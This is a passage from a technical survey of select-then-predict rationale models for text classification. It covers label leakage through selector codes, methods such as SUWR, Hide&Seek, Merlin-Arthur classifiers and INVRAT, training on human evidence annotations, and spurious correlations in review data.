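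Under this condition, a selector that must pick exactly one word has to choose without regard to what the words are, provided that any combination of words can occur. Changing the first word may affect only the probability of picking that word. But the probabilities must add up to one, and the others can't change, so this one can't either. The same argument applies to every position.

SUWR, short for "sequential unmasking without reversion", builds on this. The selector starts with the whole input hidden. At each step it either stops or reveals more of the input, and it decides whether to stop and what to reveal using only what it has already revealed. It can't hide a value again, and it must stop within a fixed number of steps. The predictor then outputs a label from the revealed values. Because the selector never has access to the values that stay hidden, they can't influence the selection.

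For example, SUWR might start with the tenth word of every review. In the swamp-water review that word is "looks", and SUWR could then reveal the next two words, "pretty gross". In another review the tenth word might be "the", and the next step would differ.

On the ten-bit task, SUWR came close to the leak-free limit without crossing it. Oosterhuis and colleagues also tested it on datasets like those of Jethani and colleagues, where each input has eleven numbers and the last determines which of the others matter. The table shows AUROC on three such datasets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

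| Inputs to the predictor | Dataset 4 | Dataset 5 | Dataset 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.558 | 0.662 | 0.692 |
| Truly relevant ones only | 0.818 | 0.823 | 0.902 |
| Picked by INVASE | 0.792 | 0.780 | 0.877 |
| Picked by REAL-X | 0.748 | 0.774 | 0.842 |
| Picked by SUWR | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.896 |

SUWR also picked the eleventh number every time. On dataset 4, a fifth of its picks were irrelevant, compared with 41.9 per cent for REAL-X and 10.2 per cent for INVASE. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that leaking methods do worse on new data because encoding the label in their selections gives them more ways to overfit.

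On small pictures of clothing, SUWR did better with six patches than a method that reveals the same ten patches of every picture. On handwritten digits, its advantage over a fixed selection nearly disappeared with more than thirty pixels. A rationale without leakage may still not look sensible. For example, SUWR correctly identified a bag from three patches on the bag's edges and an empty patch above it.

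SUWR's blind first step is probably a bigger problem for text than for images, because the middle of a clothing photograph usually contains the garment, while the tenth word of a review can be anything. SUWR must also run the selector at every step, which is slow for a long document unless it reveals many words at once. It also loses the main advantage of the 2016 design, whose selector reads the whole text and can pick out "pretty gross" directly.

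### Filling the gaps with random values

Many of the codes that leak labels depend on the blanks left by unselected words. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) describes a general model in which a separate imputation step fills each blank before the predictor receives the input. The 2016 design, L2X, INVASE and REAL-X are all special cases that delete unselected inputs or replace them with a constant. Senetaire and colleagues report more plausible selections when they instead draw several random replacements and average the predictions.

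Hide&Seek, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also uses random replacements, but trains its selector and predictor together with ordinary backpropagation. The selector gives each input a value $m_j$ between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\,\hat{x}_j,$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is a random draw from the values that input $j$ takes in the data. The penalty on the mask values starts near zero and grows during training, so the predictor can learn something before the selector has to economize.

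Ellinson and colleagues point out that a fixed replacement for an unselected feature, such as zero, can become a signal. A jointly trained model can then leave out a deciding feature, such as the troponin value, because the predictor learns what the zero stands for. Random replacements provide no fixed value to use as a signal.

On the eleven-number datasets, Hide&Seek always picked the deciding number in the median run, compared with about 51 per cent of the time for INVASE and 58 per cent for L2X. It found 97 to 99 per cent of the relevant inputs, and 3 to 4 per cent of its picks were irrelevant. A run took about five seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE. Hide&Seek selected less accurately when the inputs were real credit-card records with strong correlations. On the three datasets with a deciding feature, 28 to 39 per cent of its picks were irrelevant,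 although its F1 was still higher than that of INVASE or REAL-X.

The known weak point is where the replacements come from. Ellinson and colleagues say that a binary mask rules out leakage if the replacements are drawn from the conditional distribution, so that they fit the selected inputs. These are hard to draw, so Hide&Seek draws each replacement separately from that input's marginal distribution, which ignores the other inputs. In text, this would turn "looks pretty gross" into something like "looks seven gross", and the predictor could tell which word was replaced. Ellinson and colleagues argue that to spot replacements this way, a predictor would first have to learn how the inputs normally go together. This is a fair defense for their small networks, but BERT has already learned this in pretraining, which consists largely of guessing missing words from their context.

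Even conditional draws don't seem to rule out every code. Suppose that one token in each review is a comma or a full stop at random, regardless of the rating. The selector keeps a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones, and otherwise lets a random draw replace the token. In a positive review, the predictor then receives a full stop three times out of four, because the selector keeps one half the time and half of the remaining draws produce one. With five such tokens, a majority vote gives the right label about 90 per cent of the time, even though the replacements have the correct distribution. Random filling therefore makes codes noisier, so the selector needs more tokens to convey the label reliably. This may be enough in practice if real evidence takes fewer tokens.

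Ellinson and colleagues' main evidence that Hide&Seek doesn't leak labels is how often it picks the deciding feature. They also list REAL-X as free of leakage, which conflicts with the findings of Oosterhuis and colleagues and of Puli and colleagues. A measure such as STRIPE-X would test both methods for leakage more directly.

### An adversarial selector

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) adds an adversarial selector. Merlin is a selector trained to make the predictor, Arthur, output the correct class, and Morgana is a second selector trained to make Arthur output a wrong one. Arthur receives a selection but not the identity of the selector that made it, and can answer "don't know".

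Suppose sea and sky appear equally often in pictures of boats and islands. Merlin could use sea as a code for boats and sky for islands, but Morgana could then select the sky in a picture of a boat. Arthur's best response is to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to select the boat. This setup is close to CAR, the 2019 method with competing selectors for each class, but the proof for CAR assumed that words occur independently.

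The guarantee concerns precision: how often another example that contains the same selected feature belongs to the same class. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the rate at which Merlin fails to get the correct class from Arthur, and $\epsilon_s$ the rate at which Morgana gets a wrong one, each taken for the worse of the two classes. Researchers can measure both on test data. With equally common classes, the average precision of Merlin's selections is at least

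$$1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{(\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s}{1 - \epsilon_c + (\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's at finding the same features, and $\kappa$ measures an awkward kind of correlation. Suppose six pictures in one class contain one fish each, while one picture in the other class contains all six fish. Each fish is equally common in both classes, so it gives no information about the class. Merlin can still use fish as a code for the first class, because Morgana can exploit the code in only one picture of the second. In this example $\kappa$ is 6.

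If both error rates are 5 per cent, the bound is 0.90 for $\kappa/\alpha = 1$ but only about 0.61 for $\kappa/\alpha = 10$. At 20 it falls below 0.5, which makes it useless with two balanced classes. Nobody can yet calculate $\kappa$ for a realistic dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that $\kappa$ is small and that Morgana is about as capable as Merlin. On pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision was always above the bound computed under these assumptions, though the bound was loose for very small selections.

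They also tested whether a selector could conceal discrimination. Using census records, they trained the system to accept only men. Merlin had to show one column as the explanation and was penalised for showing "sex". They removed marital status and family relationship because these correlate with sex, so Merlin could have used them without any code. Without Morgana, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur learned the code. When they required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90 per cent of the time, Merlin showed "sex". With a larger penalty, Merlin hid the column again, but accuracy fell to 45 per cent.

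High precision does not rule out leakage. Merlin, the selector, reads the whole input and can choose one informative feature because of another that it doesn't show. The guarantee rules out a code in which a comma means "negative", but it still allows Merlin to pick "disappointed" from a film review because the review also contains "Iran".

Most of this evidence comes from tabular data and images. Jethani and colleagues tested REAL-X on synthetic numerical data, digits and X-rays. The tests of SUWR and the Merlin-Arthur classifier used similar data, and those of Hide&Seek added gene measurements. The evidence on text consists of the attack on EVAL-X with film reviews, the tests of STRIPE-X on template sentences, and a 2023 evaluation by Jethani and colleagues that included clinical notes but concerned explanations of trained models. It is therefore an open question whether SUWR or Hide&Seek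 would find good rationales in a beer review.

### Deciding first

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a scheme called predict-select-verify, which makes the first decision explicit. The predictor reads the full text and outputs a label. A selector then picks words as evidence for that label, and the last step checks that the predictor gives the same label from those words alone. They also make the evidence contrastive, so it supports the chosen label against a specific alternative.

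Accuracy doesn't suffer, because the model decides from the full text. The rationale is also openly presented as a case for a decision already made, whereas a reader of a select-then-predict model's rationale may take it for a neutral summary on which the decision rests. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that presenting it this way removes the mismatch between what the model does and what people assume it does.

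The scheme gives up the 2016 architecture's only guarantee, since every word can now affect the label. Stating openly that the supporting words are picked after the decision makes the explanation more honest, but the objection that Zheng and colleagues raised with their disguised model still applies, because the classifier is as hard to interpret as before.

Verification provides limited assurance because many different selections can pass. It also relies on the predictor treating fragments the same way it treats full texts. Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper that detects fragments and handles them differently. On film reviews, it raised one standard faithfulness score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the label F1. A wrong decision can also pass. If the predictor had wrongly classified the swamp-water review as positive, the selector could select "pretty" from "pretty gross", and the predictor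 might well label that word positive too.

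## Training the selector on human evidence annotations

Most of the selectors so far learn which words matter from the labels alone. If people mark the evidence in the training texts, the selector has a correct mask to imitate. It no longer has to find good masks by chance, and selecting a full stop to signal "positive" increases its loss. But the selector learns what people would give as the reason, which may not be what the system's decision depended on.

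### Marked phrases in film reviews

Training on human evidence annotations predates the select-then-predict model. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked three annotators to highlight phrases in film reviews, which they called rationales, that would tell someone to see or avoid the film. One annotator marked 1,800 reviews, highlighting an average of 8.55 phrases in each.

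They used the marks to train an ordinary linear classifier, with no selector. For each marked phrase they made a copy of the review without it, and required the classifier to be less confident about the copy:

$$y\,(w \cdot x - w \cdot v) \geq \mu\,(1 - \xi).$$

Here $x$ and $v$ are the word vectors of the review and the copy, $w$ is the classifier's weight vector, and $y$ is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The required margin is $\mu$, and $\xi$ allows exceptions with a penalty. Because $x$ and $v$ differ only in the deleted words, if an annotator marked "miserable pacing" in a negative review, the weights of those two words must have a clearly negative sum.

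With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5 to 92.2 per cent. Zaidan and colleagues also trained a classifier on the marked phrases alone, and it did worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases removed. They tested on full reviews, however, so the classifier trained on phrases faced unfamiliar input. The result therefore may not apply to select-then-predict models, whose predictors receive only the evidence.

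Marking phrases as well as labelling took three of four annotators roughly twice as long as labelling alone, or a little more, and took the fourth about four and a half times as long. One paid annotator marked twice as many phrases as the other, so only 42.3 per cent of the first annotator's phrases overlapped with the second's, while 69.6 per cent of the second's overlapped with the first's. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) went on to model how a given annotator chooses which phrases to mark.

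### Finding evidence in clinical trial reports

Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*, trained a selector directly on human evidence annotations. Each example in their Evidence Inference dataset combines an article of about 4,200 words with a prompt that names a treatment, a comparator and an outcome. The model must predict whether the treatment significantly increased the outcome, significantly decreased it, or made no significant difference. Doctors wrote the 10,137 prompts and marked the supporting text.

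In this pipeline, one network tags the sentences that contain evidence, and a second predicts the answer from those sentences. The table compares the pipeline with other models.

| Input to the model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Tagged sentences, tagger without the prompt | 0.402 |
| Tagged sentences, tagger with the prompt | 0.417 |
| Full article, no attention | 0.440 |
| Prompt only, no article | 0.472 |
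| Full article, attention pretrained on the marks | 0.520 |
| Human-marked evidence | 0.739 |

The pipeline did worse than a model that never received the article. The difficulty was finding the evidence, since a similar network did well when given the right text (last row).

The tagger ranked words fairly well, scoring a random evidence word above a random other word about 86 per cent of the time. A method that scores whole sentences can reach at most about 92 per cent. The problem is that evidence is rare. In the ERASER version of the dataset, an article averages 156 sentences, and the marked evidence covers 1.34 per cent of the text, or about two sentences. A tagger that found 90 per cent of the evidence sentences and wrongly picked 10 per cent of the others would return about 17 sentences, fewer than two of them relevant.

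Lehman and colleagues also found that the attention layer's ability to pick out evidence peaked during pretraining on the human evidence annotations and dropped sharply once training switched to predicting the answers. One remedy is to keep the loss on the annotations throughout training.

### The combined loss

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, add a loss on the mask to the loss on the label. With their weight for marked words included, it is

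$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{l} \sum_{t=1}^{l} w_t\, \ell(a_t, p_t).$$

The annotation $a_t$ is 1 if the annotator marked word $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_t$ is the selector's value for that word. The cross-entropy $\ell(a_t, p_t)$ is $-\log p_t$ for a marked word and $-\log(1 - p_t)$ for an unmarked one. The weight $w_t$ is $w for marked words and 1 for the rest, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the marks relative to the label. This cross-entropy term replaces the length penalty because the annotator's marks already show how many words to select.

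Suppose an annotator marks "pretty gross" in "looks pretty gross, actually", and the selector's values for the four words are 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.1. With $w = 1$, the losses are 0.22, 0.51, 0.11 and 0.11. An unmarked full stop with a value of 0.95 would have a loss of 3.0, so codes made of punctuation raise the loss sharply.

The weight $w$ matters because marked words are rare. On Evidence Inference, a selector that never picks anything agrees with the annotators on almost 99 per cent of the words. If $q$ is the true chance that an annotator would mark a word, the value that minimizes the mask loss is

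$$p = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q},$$

which exceeds 0.5 when $q > 1/(1+w)$. With $w = 1$, the selector picks a word only if an annotator would probably mark it. With $w = 5$, a chance of 17 per cent is enough. Carton and colleagues tried weights of 1, 3 and 5. On MultiRC, where annotators marked about 52 of 336 tokens, a weight of 5 gives marked and unmarked words about equal influence. Evidence Inference would need a weight of about 74. The BERT-to-BERT pipeline of DeYoung and colleagues, which uses BERT both to pick evidence and to predict, takes another route and trains its selector on a fresh random sample of unmarked sentences in each epoch.

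An experiment by Carton and colleagues gives a good reason to favor recall. When they deleted random words from the human rationales for MultiRC, a BERT classifier still did better on the rationales than on the full text until about 40 per cent of the words were gone. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm.

Unmarked words can also be relevant. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators that they didn't need to mark everything. In ERASER, the original marks cover 9.35 per cent of the text of the film reviews in the training data, but annotators who marked all the evidence in 50 validation reviews covered 19.1 per cent. Perhaps half of the real evidence is therefore unmarked, and the loss penalizes the selector for picking it.

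Researchers also have to choose whether the selector picks words or sentences. Carton and colleagues tried averaging its scores over each sentence and picking whole sentences, which suits datasets where annotators marked sentences. This improved accuracy on MultiRC but made no real difference on FEVER.

### What the predictor trains on

The predictor can train on the passages people marked or on the ones the selector picks. DeYoung and colleagues trained the predictor in their BERT-to-BERT pipeline on the human-marked passages, a practice known as teacher forcing. The predictor then can't learn a code from the selector's choices, because it never trains on them. When the model is used, however, the predictor receives the selector's picks, which include irrelevant sentences and miss relevant ones, and it hasn't learned to handle these errors. Training on the selector's picks removes this mismatch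 but means the predictor could again learn a code.

The table compares the pipeline with the 2016 design, trained with and without human annotations. Each cell gives the task score, then token F1 against the human rationales.

| Dataset | 2016 design, labels only | 2016 design, with marks | BERT-to-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.461 / 0.000 | 0.461 / 0.000 | 0.708 / 0.468 |
| BoolQ | 0.380 / 0.000 | 0.381 / 0.000 | 0.544 / 0.134 |
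| FEVER | 0.718 / 0.000 | 0.719 / 0.234 | 0.877 / 0.812 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.920 / 0.322 | 0.914 / 0.285 | 0.860 / 0.145 |
| MultiRC | 0.648 / 0.000 | 0.655 / 0.456 | 0.633 / 0.412 |
| CoS-E | 0.476 / 0.000 | 0.477 / 0.331 | 0.344 / 0.519 |
| e-SNLI | 0.903 / 0.379 | 0.917 / 0.692 | 0.733 / 0.701 |

In the 2016 design, training the selector on human evidence annotations made its choices agree much more closely with people's on four datasets and hardly changed the task scores on any. The selector learned to pick very different words, and the predictor did about as well with them.

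On the first three datasets, the 2016 design used older word vectors instead of BERT, so only the last four rows allow a fair comparison with the pipeline. In those rows, the 2016 design always predicts better. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that having to pick whole sentences hurts the pipeline, but on e-SNLI and CoS-E it picks single words and does worst of all. The mismatch may be the cause, at least on e-SNLI, where the position of the marks partly reveals the label. Carton and colleagues found that a classifier trained partly on these human rationales was almost 100 per cent accurate on them, probably because of label leakage. A predictor that has learned to rely on the position of the marks will make mistakes when a selector has to guess them.

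### How much annotation helps

Zaidan and colleagues got most of the benefit of evidence annotations when only half of the training reviews had them. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy was 88.5 per cent with no annotations, 91.7 with half of the reviews annotated and 92.2 with all of them annotated. With 800 reviews, the figures were 86.9, 89.2 and 89.3.

Jain and colleagues trained FRESH and the 2016 design with human evidence annotations for 0, 20, 50 and 100 per cent of the training examples. In FRESH, the annotations supplemented the importance scores that the tagger learns to reproduce. On the abstracts from Evidence Inference, annotations improved FRESH's predictions slightly and those of the 2016 design considerably, though the 2016 design's results still varied a lot between runs. On MultiRC they helped neither model. The 2016 design had more room to improve on Evidence Inference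 because it was far behind FRESH there without annotations. Its task was also easier than in the ERASER comparison, where annotations did not help it on the same dataset. ERASER used full articles, in which evidence makes up little more than 1 per cent of the text, compared with about 10 per cent of an abstract.

Very few human annotations may be enough if the aim is only to agree with people. In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) trained a selector on SST with annotations for 0.5 per cent of the training sentences, a few dozen in all, and repeated the annotated sentences so that every batch contained some. The selector's agreement with human annotations, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, was about 0.75. With all the annotations it was between 0.83 and 0.86, and a gradient-based method that used none reached 0.48.

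### When human evidence is not enough for the model

A person who marks evidence relies on background knowledge that a classifier may lack. Carton and colleagues tested this by giving human rationales to a BERT classifier trained on full texts. Accuracy rose from 68.1 to 73.9 per cent on MultiRC, but fell from 90.2 to 89.4 on FEVER and from 89.7 to 73.9 on e-SNLI. These figures probably understate the value of the rationales, because the classifier had not trained on fragments. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) rates human rationales as strong for FEVER, MultiRC and film reviews, mixed for e-SNLI, and poor for SST and WikiAttack.

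Even on MultiRC, the classifier answered wrongly from 26 per cent of the human rationales, and in about a quarter of those cases it would have been right with the full text. In one FEVER example, the claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The claim is easy to reject given the statement that the company belongs to the Chinese conglomerate Wanda Group, but the human rationale leaves that statement out.

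Carton and colleagues then trained models with different combinations of weights, sentence-level selection and other changes. The table gives label accuracy as a percentage, with token F1 against human rationales in brackets.

| Dataset | BERT, full text | 2016 design, labels only | With marks, equal weights | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.2 (22.2) | 67.0 (46.5) | 71.2 (57.1) |
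| FEVER | 90.2 | 88.3 (22.6) | 90.7 (68.4) | 91.5 (81.2) |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 88.9 (40.6) | 87.8 (58.7) | 90.1 (59.6) |

With equal weights, training on the human annotations roughly doubled or tripled token F1 on MultiRC and FEVER, but accuracy on MultiRC stayed the same. The best versions beat the full-text classifier on all three datasets, though not significantly on e-SNLI. However, the best versions on MultiRC and FEVER were each chosen from 72 models, while the equal-weights model was chosen from three.

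The best versions all give the predictor the whole text. They add a vector to each word that shows whether the selector picked it, and the predictor learns how to use this information. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that such rationales offer only a weak guarantee that the predictor used the picked words. So the clearest gains in accuracy from human annotations come from models that have dropped the defining restriction of the select-then-predict design, which is that the predictor sees only the picked words.

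They also tried ignoring the human rationales that led the classifier to a wrong answer. This made no difference to accuracy on MultiRC and lowered it on the other two datasets. The selector's agreement with people also fell on the useful rationales, possibly because there was less training data.

### Training for agreement and faithfulness together

UNIREX, the method of Chan and colleagues, also lets the classifier read the full text, but trains it to depend on the picked words. The loss is

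$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha_c \mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \alpha_p \mathcal{L}_{\text{plaus}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{plaus}}$ is the cross-entropy against the human mask. If $C(\cdot)$ is the classifier's prediction loss on a given input, $x$ the full text and $r$ the rationale, the two terms for faithfulness are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = \max\big(-m_c,\; C(x) - C(x \setminus r)\big) + m_c, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} = \max\big(-m_s,\; C(r) - C(x)\big) + m_s.$$

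The comprehensiveness term falls as removing the rationale makes the prediction worse, and the sufficiency term falls as the rationale alone becomes enough for the prediction. The margins $m_c$ and $m_s$ limit how far training pushes each difference.

Picking the highest-scoring words is not differentiable, so when UNIREX's selector is a separate network, it learns only from the human annotations. The faithfulness terms train the classifier to fit the selector's explanation.

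An experiment on SST shows how freely one can do this. Chan and colleagues fixed the importance scores in advance and trained only the classifier. The table shows how far the probability of the predicted label fell when they removed the top-scored words (a large drop is good) and when they kept only those words (a small drop is good).

| Source of the scores | Drop without the words | Drop with only the words | Accuracy (%) |
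|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks | 0.232 | 0.249 | 93.8 |
| Human marks, reversed | 0.242 | 0.357 | 93.5 |
| Random | 0.171 | 0.327 | 94.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 | 93.0 |

The integrated gradients method computes scores from the classifier itself. By the first measure, the classifier came to depend on unmarked words at least as much as on the words people had marked, with almost the same accuracy. Human marks did better by the second measure, though. The results vary between runs, but they give little reason to think that a classifier naturally relies on the words people would choose.

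Training a separate selector on human annotations alone gave drops of 0.142 and 0.255 on SST, not much better than the 0.119 and 0.258 of integrated gradients applied to an ordinary classifier. Adding the faithfulness terms changed the drops to 0.319 and 0.167 and lowered accuracy from 94.9 to 93.8 per cent. On average across five datasets, the version trained only for agreement with the annotations had the best agreement and accuracy in its group but the worst faithfulness. However, UNIREX trains on the same quantities that these faithfulness scores measure, and the wrapper built by Hsia and colleagues shows that a model can score well by treating fragments differently from complete inputs.

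### Annotations written by models

Human annotations are expensive, so researchers have long looked for ways to annotate evidence automatically. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports that automatic annotations were just as helpful as human ones. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) used the 2016 design to mark words in tasks with plenty of labelled data. Language models can now annotate evidence too, as they did in Gupta and colleagues' study of overdose deaths.

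A selector trained this way learns the marking model's errors. If a model of the 2016 design marks the evidence and has learned to select hyphens, the new selector is trained to treat hyphens as correct evidence. High agreement with machine marks is also weaker evidence that rationales are plausible than high agreement with human marks, unless someone checks a sample by hand. The overdose study has one advantage here, because its models had to find particular features rather than evidence for a verdict.

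### Acceptable evidence for a decision made elsewhere

Training on human evidence annotations makes explanations more convincing, but a convincing explanation can still mislead. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) found that people preferred explanations from attention trained on human rationales to those from ordinary attention.

Chan and colleagues showed five annotators 50 sentences from SST with a model's rationale highlighted, and asked them to guess which label the model had predicted. One of the models was A2R, a true select-then-predict model, with added training on human evidence annotations. The annotators guessed its prediction correctly only 41.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, although they were more confident than with any other model's rationales. With UNIREX's rationales they were right 83.6 per cent of the time. A2R's highlights looked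 like human evidence for the correct label, but its predictor often output the other one. The rationales were faithful by construction, because the predictor received only the highlighted words, and they were plausible, but they still misled people about the model's prediction. The study is small, and the annotators didn't agree closely with one another, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

In that case a reader who sees the model's output can at least notice that it doesn't fit the highlights. It is harder to notice when a selector decides on other grounds and then shows acceptable evidence for its decision, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of "Iran" and "disappointed". They object to the word "rationale", partly because it suggests human intent behind the selection. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) openly uses a similar arrangement for written explanations. A language model is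 trained to write what a particular annotator would say, and when it is used, it receives probabilities that a separate classifier has already computed.

One reply is that a selector trained without task labels is less likely to signal the answer through the text it selects. In the BERT-to-BERT pipeline, the selector learns only to reproduce human annotations, so its training doesn't reward it for steering the predictor. The predictor learns from the passages people annotated, so it has no opportunity to learn a code from the selector. This seems a real advantage over joint training, even when joint training includes human annotations.

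But the marks can depend on the label. Zaidan's annotator marked phrases that supported each review's known class. Suppose a review contains one sentence of praise and one complaint, and 80 per cent of similar reviews are positive. The annotator would mark the praise if the review is positive and the complaint if it is negative. A selector that imitates these marks as well as possible gives the praise a probability of 0.8 and the complaint 0.2, so it picks only the praise and the predictor outputs "positive". The selector has in effect determined the predicted class, although it never received a label in training.

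The reply is stronger when people would mark the same text whatever the answer. In a trial report, the evidence is the sentence that compares the treatments on the outcome in question, whether or not the difference was significant, so a tagger can find it without knowing the result. One could test this directly by changing "p < 0.05" to "p = 0.4" in the article and checking whether the tagger still picks the same sentence.

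## Keeping spurious correlations out of the rationale

A selector trained only on ratings may pick remarks about a beer's taste as evidence for its smell rating, though a person marking the evidence would probably skip them. The aspect ratings in the full BeerAdvocate collection are correlated, so words about smell help to predict the appearance rating, and words about taste help to predict the smell rating. Such a link is called a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data even though the words are not a reason for the label. Lei and colleagues filtered the reviews to reduce the problem, but later work returns to the correlated reviews and changes the training objective instead.

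### Why informative words can be the wrong words

The usual objective is to pick the words that reveal most about the label, known as the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion:

$$\max_Z I(Y;Z) = \max_Z \big[H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)\big].$$

$Z$ is the rationale and $Y$ is the label. $H(Y)$ is fixed, so the selector minimizes $H(Y \mid Z)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the rationale is known. The predictor's loss estimates this uncertainty.

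*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which half of all beers come from a good brand. The remarks about smell and taste each match the brand's quality 90 per cent of the time, and the smell rating matches the smell remark 90 per cent of the time. Each remark is either positive or negative, so there are four kinds of review.

| Smell remark | Taste remark | Share of reviews | Chance of a positive smell rating |
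|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 41% | 90% |
| positive | negative | 9% | 90% |
| negative | positive | 9% | 10% |
| negative | negative | 41% | 10% |

The last column depends only on the smell remark. But 82 per cent of reviews with a positive taste remark also have a positive smell remark, so given only a positive taste remark, the probability of a positive smell rating is $0.82 \times 0.9 + 0.18 \times 0.1 = 0.756$. The smell remark removes 0.53 bits of the one bit of uncertainty about the rating, the taste remark removes 0.20, and a remark about the bottle removes none.

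The smell remark is still the best choice here. But a selector that starts by choosing irrelevant words lowers its loss by switching to either remark, and lock-in can then keep it on the wrong one.

Even perfect training may not keep spurious correlations out of the rationale. In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) construct a case in which remarks about smell, palate and the beer overall each predict the smell rating with 90 per cent accuracy. MMI therefore does not rank the smell remark above the others, even though in their model the overall remark is a consequence of the smell rating and the palate remark depends on the other two. If the rationale has room for two remarks, adding the overall remark to the smell remark improves the MMI score, because it cuts the remaining uncertainty about the rating from 0.47 to 0.26 bits.

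### Comparing environments

Chang and colleagues' method, INVRAT, relies on spurious links being less stable than real ones. It divides the training data into groups called environments and looks for words that predict the label equally well in all of them. Suppose the smell remark is positive in 50 per cent of reviews in one environment and 60 per cent in another, and the rest of their example stays the same.

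| Remark | Positive remark is right: first environment | Second environment | Negative remark is right: first environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Overall | 0.900 | 0.926 | 0.900 | 0.867 |
| Palate | 0.900 | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.883 |

Only the smell remark keeps its meaning. The condition that INVRAT imposes is that the label is independent of the environment $E$ given the rationale:

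$$Y \perp E \mid Z \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad H(Y \mid Z, E) = H(Y \mid Z).$$

To enforce it, two predictors learn from the same rationale, and only one of them also receives the environment. If their losses are $\mathcal{L}_i$ (without the environment) and $\mathcal{L}_e$ (with it), the selector minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_i + \lambda\, h(\mathcal{L}_i - \mathcal{L}_e),$$

where $h$ is an increasing function. Picking the overall remark incurs a penalty because the second predictor can adjust its confidence to each environment.

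The penalty in this example is tiny. With two environments of equal size, knowing the environment lowers the loss for the overall remark by only about 0.001, compared with a prediction loss of 0.33. A rationale containing both the smell and the overall remark would have no penalty, since the two together predict the rating equally well in both environments. The penalty can exclude the overall remark only if the environments also differ in how that remark depends on the rating.

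Chang and colleagues tested such a case with film reviews. They inserted a comma or a full stop at the beginning of each sentence. The mark matched the label 90 per cent of the time in one training environment and 70 per cent in the other. In the test data these rates fell to 10 and 30 per cent, so the mark usually matched the wrong label. The 2016 design picked the inserted marks in 78.2 per cent of test reviews and was 72.3 per cent accurate. INVRAT never picked them and was 87.1 per cent accurate.

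The experiment left out the model with a complement predictor, which would be bound to fail here. That model is trained to leave no evidence of the label among the unselected words, so it would have to select every inserted comma. Adding a complement predictor to prevent degeneration can therefore make the problem of spurious correlations worse.

For the beer reviews, one environment was the quarter in which the other aspects' ratings best predicted the target rating, and the other was the next quarter. Each environment had 5,000 training reviews. The table gives the token F1, in per cent, of 20-word rationales against human rationales.

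| Aspect | 2016 design | With complement predictor | INVRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 12.3 | 14.5 | 53.5 |
| Aroma | 34.3 | 35.8 | 42.6 |
| Palate | 21.6 | 22.6 | 48.0 |

For appearance, the model with a complement predictor was slightly more accurate than INVRAT on the validation data (82.6 compared with 81.3 per cent), but its rationales were mostly not about appearance. People who saw only the rationales guessed the intended aspect most often when the rationales came from INVRAT.

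### What a good split requires

INVRAT assumes that the environment can change which remarks are common but not how the true reason leads to the label. Chang and colleagues suggest beer brands as environments, which seems plausible because some brands look better and others taste better. The split they actually used is harder to defend because it depends on the rating the model has to predict.

The four kinds of review in the first table show the problem. Suppose one environment contains the reviews whose smell rating agrees with the taste remark and the other contains the rest. A positive smell remark accompanies a positive smell rating 98 per cent of the time in the first environment and 66 per cent in the second, so the smell remark fails the test even though it is the true reason for the rating. The taste remark fails by much more, since it always agrees with the rating in the first environment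 and never does in the second. The penalty would still favor the smell remark, which may be why the method worked.

Liu and colleagues object that splitting the data into useful environments requires knowing the spurious features in advance, and that a fixed set of environments can't cover unknown features. They cite a proof by Lin and colleagues that removing all non-causal features by partitioning a dataset is nearly impossible. Chang and colleagues say their method doesn't require knowing the unwanted pattern beforehand. This is true of the training objective, but in both experiments they built the environments around a correlation they already knew.

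This is less of a drawback when people know which bias they want to remove. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) applies the method to toxic language classifiers.

Another option is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each review with the label and the relevant text reversed. If every review in the first table gets a copy with the opposite smell remark and smell rating but the same taste remark, the taste remark predicts the smell rating only half the time. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* cites a proof that perfect augmentation removes all the spurious information. But such copies are hard to produce without already knowing which words are about smell.

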